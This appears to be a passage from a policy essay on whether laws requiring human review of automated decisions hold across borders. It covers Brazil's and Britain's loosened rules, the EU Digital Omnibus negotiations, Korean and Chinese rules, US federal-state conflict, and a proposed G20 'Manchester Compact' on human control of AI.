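A reviewer may notice an error and still approve it because disagreeing could count against them. Inspectors can look for this pressure in bonus plans, targets and disciplinary records. The naviHealth documents that set a target of staying within 1% of the software's projection are more revealing than any statement that staff were free to disagree.

Pay per file is a similar warning sign. A reviewer who earns €0.50 per file makes €3 an hour by spending ten minutes on each, and €90 an hour by spending twenty seconds. Training is unlikely to overcome that difference. Documents that set such terms are fairly good evidence because a company needs them to manage its staff, so it can't simply write a false set for the regulator. But managers can also apply pressure verbally, which confidential interviews with reviewers, especially former ones, would help uncover.

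### The 2027 joint action on recruitment

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, relies on a combination of these signs. Under its guidance on AI, reviewers should weigh the software's recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the software and can't show that they really assessed its output, the decisions may count as solely automated. This is a sensible way to use the override rate, because a company whose reviewers rarely disagree with the software can still use other evidence to show that their review was real. Britain's new Article 22A also requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling.

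The next large test in the EU will be in hiring. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, has chosen automated recruitment for its joint enforcement action in 2027. According to *Automated Recruitment*, an article by the compliance company Privacy Track, the action will cover the right not to face solely automated decisions and the right of access to one's data. National authorities can choose whether to join, and those that do may open investigations or only gather facts.

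Privacy Track advises employers to examine how often recruiters depart from the software's recommendations, whether they can see the underlying data, and whether overriding the software causes them trouble. It also warns about tools that hide low-ranked candidates from the recruiter's default view. Nobody formally rejects these candidates, so there may be no reviews or overrides to examine.

The authorities haven't yet published their method, which may be a questionnaire or an audit guide. With a questionnaire, they would find employers that have no reviewers and admit it, but an employer with nominal review would describe its procedure and say that a recruiter considers every recommendation. Authorities would therefore catch more missing reviews but no more nominal ones, which, according to the calculation, would lead employers to buy more signatures. They would learn more by asking for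 payroll figures and a random sample of rejected applications, then checking how many of them anyone had opened.

Applicants could help regulators by using their right of access. One rejected applicant who obtains her score learns little about how the employer uses it. But if several hundred applicants to the same employer pooled their scores and results, they could see whether any of them with a score below a certain level had been interviewed.

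## Does the requirement stay uniform across borders?

A review mandate works only if it covers the firms that compete with one another, and none applies worldwide. Brazil and Britain have loosened their rules, and the EU may follow. China, South Korea and some American states have added rules.

How much differences between national laws matter depends on the market. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, so a lender can't escape it by moving to New York. Everyone who lends to people in Germany faces the same rule, so a looser law elsewhere gives none of them an advantage. Exporters are less protected, because a factory that pays people to check its hiring software competes with factories abroad that don't. Governments also compete to attract AI companies, and may see a review mandate as a handicap even if it costs local lenders very little.

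### Brazil removes the human reviewer

In August 2018, Brazil adopted a data protection law, modelled largely on the GDPR, that gave people the right to have a human review decisions made solely by software. That December the outgoing president, Michel Temer, issued a measure that kept the right to a review but dropped the requirement that a human do it. Congress restored the requirement in 2019, under rules that the regulator would adapt to each company's size and the amount of data it handled. The new president, Jair Bolsonaro, vetoed that clause, and Congress let the veto stand.

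Brazilians can therefore still ask for a review, but a machine may carry it out. If the woman who wanted a car loan lived in São Paulo, the lender could run her file through the same program again and get the same score. A scoring program from 2019 could not have processed her explanation that she missed a payment while in hospital. A present-day language model could, so a machine's review might have some value, but the lender would still control both decisions.

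Bolsonaro's stated reason for the veto was cost. He argued that human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would reduce the supply of credit. He didn't argue that Brazil had to keep up with other countries. A $5 review would be a tenth of a $50 loan from a phone app, so the cost argument has some force for very small loans but almost none for a $20,000 car loan. Nobody could have measured the cost at the time, because the law took effect only in 2020 and no company had yet employed reviewers under it.

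In December 2024 Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill that would bring back a right to human review for high-risk systems, and sent it to the lower house.

### Britain reverses the default

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Under the old rule, a company could let software make a significant decision alone only if one of three exceptions applied. Now it can usually rely on any of the ordinary grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

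In return, the company must tell people about the decision, let them respond, and give them a human review if they ask. Ministers can also issue regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement, and these could either rule out or accept 20-second approvals.

A lender that already relied on the contract exception will notice little difference. The change matters more to companies that have no contract with the person, such as credit agencies. The Austrian agency KSV1870 qualified for none of the three exceptions, but a British agency in the same position could try to rely on its legitimate interests.

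Britain openly lowered its requirement to promote economic growth. In 2021 a government taskforce on growth and regulatory reform recommended scrapping Article 22, arguing that it made AI costly and impractical to use. After a consultation, ministers decided to keep a right to human review, which Brazil had removed. The government later promoted the whole act as worth £10 billion to the economy over ten years, though much of it has nothing to do with automated decisions.

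### The European Commission's proposal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed its own rewrite of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The current article states a right and then lists three exceptions. Under the proposal, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" if it meets one of the same three conditions.

Logically, the two versions are almost the same, since a ban with three exceptions allows the same decisions as a permission with three conditions. But European courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and would have less reason to if the article no longer began by stating a right.

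The change to the contract exception was more important. A company could rely on the exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise", that is, even if a person could have made it instead. This would settle one of the questions before the CJEU in the Austrian mail-order case. An explanatory clause would have required companies to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, so they would never have to compare software with a person.

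Under this wording, the lender with 5,000 applications a day could let software refuse people and keep two reviewers for complaints, with much less fear that a court would find automation unnecessary. Applicants would keep their right to a human review afterwards. EDRi warned that this review could become a formality, although it already can under the present article. The proposal might also have reduced the number of nominal reviewers, since a lender that may lawfully automate has less need to pay someone to click "approve". However, having a nominal reviewer could still help the lender avoid the article's duties.

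The proposal then went to the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, and to the European Parliament. The Council's drafts have changed direction twice:

| Text | Basic rule | Contract exception |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR now in force | A right not to face a solely automated decision | Automation must be "necessary" |
| Commission, November 2025 | Software may decide alone if a condition is met | Applies even if a person could decide |
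| Council draft, February 2026 | No change to the GDPR | No change to the GDPR |
| Council draft, May 2026 | A right not to face a solely automated decision | A person's ability to decide doesn't rule out automation |

The Council of the EU's February draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), left out the amendment. EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) and urged governments not to reopen the question, but they did. The May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) put the right back at the start of the article but kept the Commission's looser reading of "necessary" in an explanatory clause. If that text survives, the article will keep its familiar wording, but companies will still get most of what the Commission offered them.

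EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reports that a group of countries led by Germany and Poland blocked the compromise at the end of June. Some of the governments and companies that wanted a delay thought the text didn't loosen the rules enough, so the block was hardly a defence of human review. The Council agreed a position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

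Negotiations between the two institutions can't start until Parliament has agreed its position. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a joint draft by two parliamentary committees that largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text. In November a coalition was still urging legislators not to sacrifice people's rights for the sake of simplification. LDH, the French group that represented the Uber drivers, published the appeal as *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). For now, Article 22 has not changed since 2018.

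The Commission's stated reason for rewriting this article was legal certainty, while the reason for the package as a whole was competitiveness. The Irish minister Thomas Byrne said the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). EDRi calls this a race to the bottom, in which the EU weakens people's rights because others do, and complains that the Commission never carried out a proper impact assessment. Without one, it is hard to know whether Article 22 puts European companies at any real disadvantage. The same drive for simplification has already delayed the AI Act's oversight duties until December 2027.

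Even if the rewrite passes, some people will keep stronger protection under other EU laws. A refused borrower can ask for a human assessment under the Consumer Credit Directive, and a platform can suspend a driver only if a person makes the decision. Job applicants have no comparable law of their own, so they would lose the most.

### Where review is spreading

Other countries have copied the European rule. In 2019 Kenya adopted a right not to face solely automated decisions, and Nigeria did so in 2023. People in Switzerland can ask for a human to review such a decision, and people in Quebec can put their case to an employee who is able to review it. These laws mostly share the EU rule's weakness, since they apply only when software decides alone. India's 2023 data protection law, however, includes no such right.

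China matters most for the sceptics' prediction that the countries without mandates will become the most powerful. Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on them, and refuse a decision that software made alone. In 2022 the country's highest court also told judges that AI may assist them but may not decide cases. These rules probably restrain companies more than the Chinese state, and we can infer little from them about how many people use their rights. But a European government can't easily argue that it must drop human review because China has none.

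South Korea went further after it had already satisfied the EU. Since March 2024, Koreans have been able to object to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The company must then stop applying the decision, have a person reconsider it, or explain it, unless it has a good reason to refuse. The right to reject a decision outright doesn't apply if the person consented to automation or if the decision was needed for a contract, as it will be for many loans.

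A separate Korean law, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires human supervision of "high-impact" AI, including software for hiring and lending. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. At $30 an hour, the 105 reviewers in the lending example would cost more than the maximum fine every day, so a large lender could treat the fine as a minor expense.

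Most of these laws, old and new, are converging on a design in which software may make the decision and a person reviews it on request. Britain got there by loosening a stricter rule, and Korea by adding a right where it had none. Governments are therefore not simply weakening protections to compete with each other, but few are willing to require a person to approve each decision in advance.

### American states against the federal government

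In the United States, states have written most of the review mandates, and the federal government has tried to stop them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December President Trump instead signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. The order set up a Justice Department group to challenge those laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them.

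This is the clearest case of a government attacking such rules for the sake of international competition. The order describes a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI that American companies can win only if they are free from cumbersome regulation. Letting a refused borrower ask for a human review would have little effect on that race, because it has little to do with how quickly a laboratory can build a better model. But the order targets a broad group of laws, so a modest review mandate can be eliminated along with the others.

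Only an act of Congress or a court ruling can override a state law, so a president can't do it by executive order. States have kept adding rules, including California and Colorado in autumn 2026, although xAI's challenge has put enforcement in Colorado on hold. States also loosen their own rules, as Utah has done for AI prescriptions.

The order also objects that companies would have to follow fifty different sets of rules. Supporters of a legal floor could agree, because one federal review mandate would bind competitors in every state. But Congress could make the law equally uniform by overriding the state laws and putting nothing in their place, which would leave nobody with a right to review.

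### Why a large market's rule may not travel

The EU has often set rules for the rest of the world without a treaty. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Companies that can't afford to lose European customers follow the EU's rule, and many apply it everywhere because one product is cheaper to make than two. Having paid to comply, they then have a reason to ask their own governments for the same rule, so that local rivals must pay too.

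Phone chargers are an example of the first stage. The EU required new phones to use a common charging port from December 2024, and Apple had already switched its new iPhones to that port worldwide. A separate European model would have required extra designs, stock and accessories.

Human review is much easier to divide by country, because software can route each application according to where the applicant lives. Suppose a fifth of the lender's 5,000 daily applications come from the EU, and the law there requires a ten-minute review of each. The lender would need 21 reviewers for the EU applications, or 105 to review all of them. Sorting applications by country costs almost nothing and saves the lender from hiring the other 84 reviewers, who would cost about $5 million a year at $30 an hour.

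The second stage then fails too. A lender that reviews only its European files bears no extra cost at home, so it has no reason to lobby for a mandate there that would impose the same cost on its rivals.

Some companies have extended data rights across borders, and others have limited them. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Microsoft promised to extend its main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook moved more than 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish company to its American one, which put them beyond the GDPR's reach. More companies would probably make Facebook's choice about human review, because each review costs the same, whereas letting everyone download their data costs little once the software exists.

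The AI Act may spread further, because some of its duties concern product design. A company that builds an override button and a decision log into its hiring software for European customers will probably sell the same version in Texas. An employer there would get the button, but no EU law would require the employer to pay anyone to use it.

The EU can also press other governments directly. It allows personal data to flow freely to a country if the Commission finds that the country's law protects data well enough. Companies there benefit from this free flow, so their government has a reason to seek approval. But the Commission has not insisted on human review. It approved Japan in 2019 and South Korea in 2021, when neither had a general right against automated decisions. In December 2025 it renewed its approval of Britain, whose Parliament had already passed the new, looser rules.

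### The Manchester Compact

Britain made the broadest attempt at a common rule on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and be kept from people who would misuse it. Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement.

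The compact is about keeping people in command of the most powerful systems. It would not give the woman a reviewer for her car loan, and Britain could sign it without changing Articles 22A to 22D. But it addresses the kind of competition in which borders matter most, because a country can't protect itself from a dangerous system abroad by regulating its own companies.

Britain wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although some in Parliament are pressing for stronger rules at home. Waiting keeps Britain out of the position of the lender in the two-lender game that pays for review while its rival automates. But if every government waits for the others, none will act. Britain would also have a stronger case for an agreement if it had already accepted the rule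 itself.

The compact would first need verification to work as a legal floor. Suppose two states have the payoffs from the lenders' game, and each values a year's earnings at 90% of the previous year's. A state that secretly gives up human control gains 3 in each year before the other finds out and responds, and loses 2 in each year after that. It comes out behind if it hides this for four years, but ahead if it hides it for five. If a short lead in self-improving AI can't be reversed, even a few months of hidden violation may be too long.

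*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification can give countries more confidence that others are keeping shared safety commitments, and could widen what China and the United States can agree on. A very large data centre is hard to hide because of its buildings and power supply. Inspectors would have much more trouble establishing whether the people inside still make the important decisions, for the same reasons that a regulator struggles to tell whether a loan officer has read a file. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. It is also offering its expertise to other countries, which could help them carry out checks.

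The compact would also need penalties, and Britain has not proposed any. The G20 has no court and can't fine its members. A treaty can instead put countries that stay outside it at a disadvantage. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in them with countries that hadn't joined. A compact on AI could restrict trade in advanced chips in a similar way, but only if the countries that control the supply agreed.

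The hardest requirement to meet is getting the United States and China to participate. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can take the lead but needs both countries to take part. Each regards the other as the problem, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

The United States and China have at least begun to talk. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China did not immediately say whether it would accept. The proposal left out American limits on chip exports, the most obvious means of imposing a penalty.

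The United States and China have agreed on human control once before. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement had no inspectors or penalties, but neither country had much to gain by giving that decision to AI. The compact would ask both countries to slow their development of a technology in which each wants to lead, so it would be much less likely to hold without enforcement.
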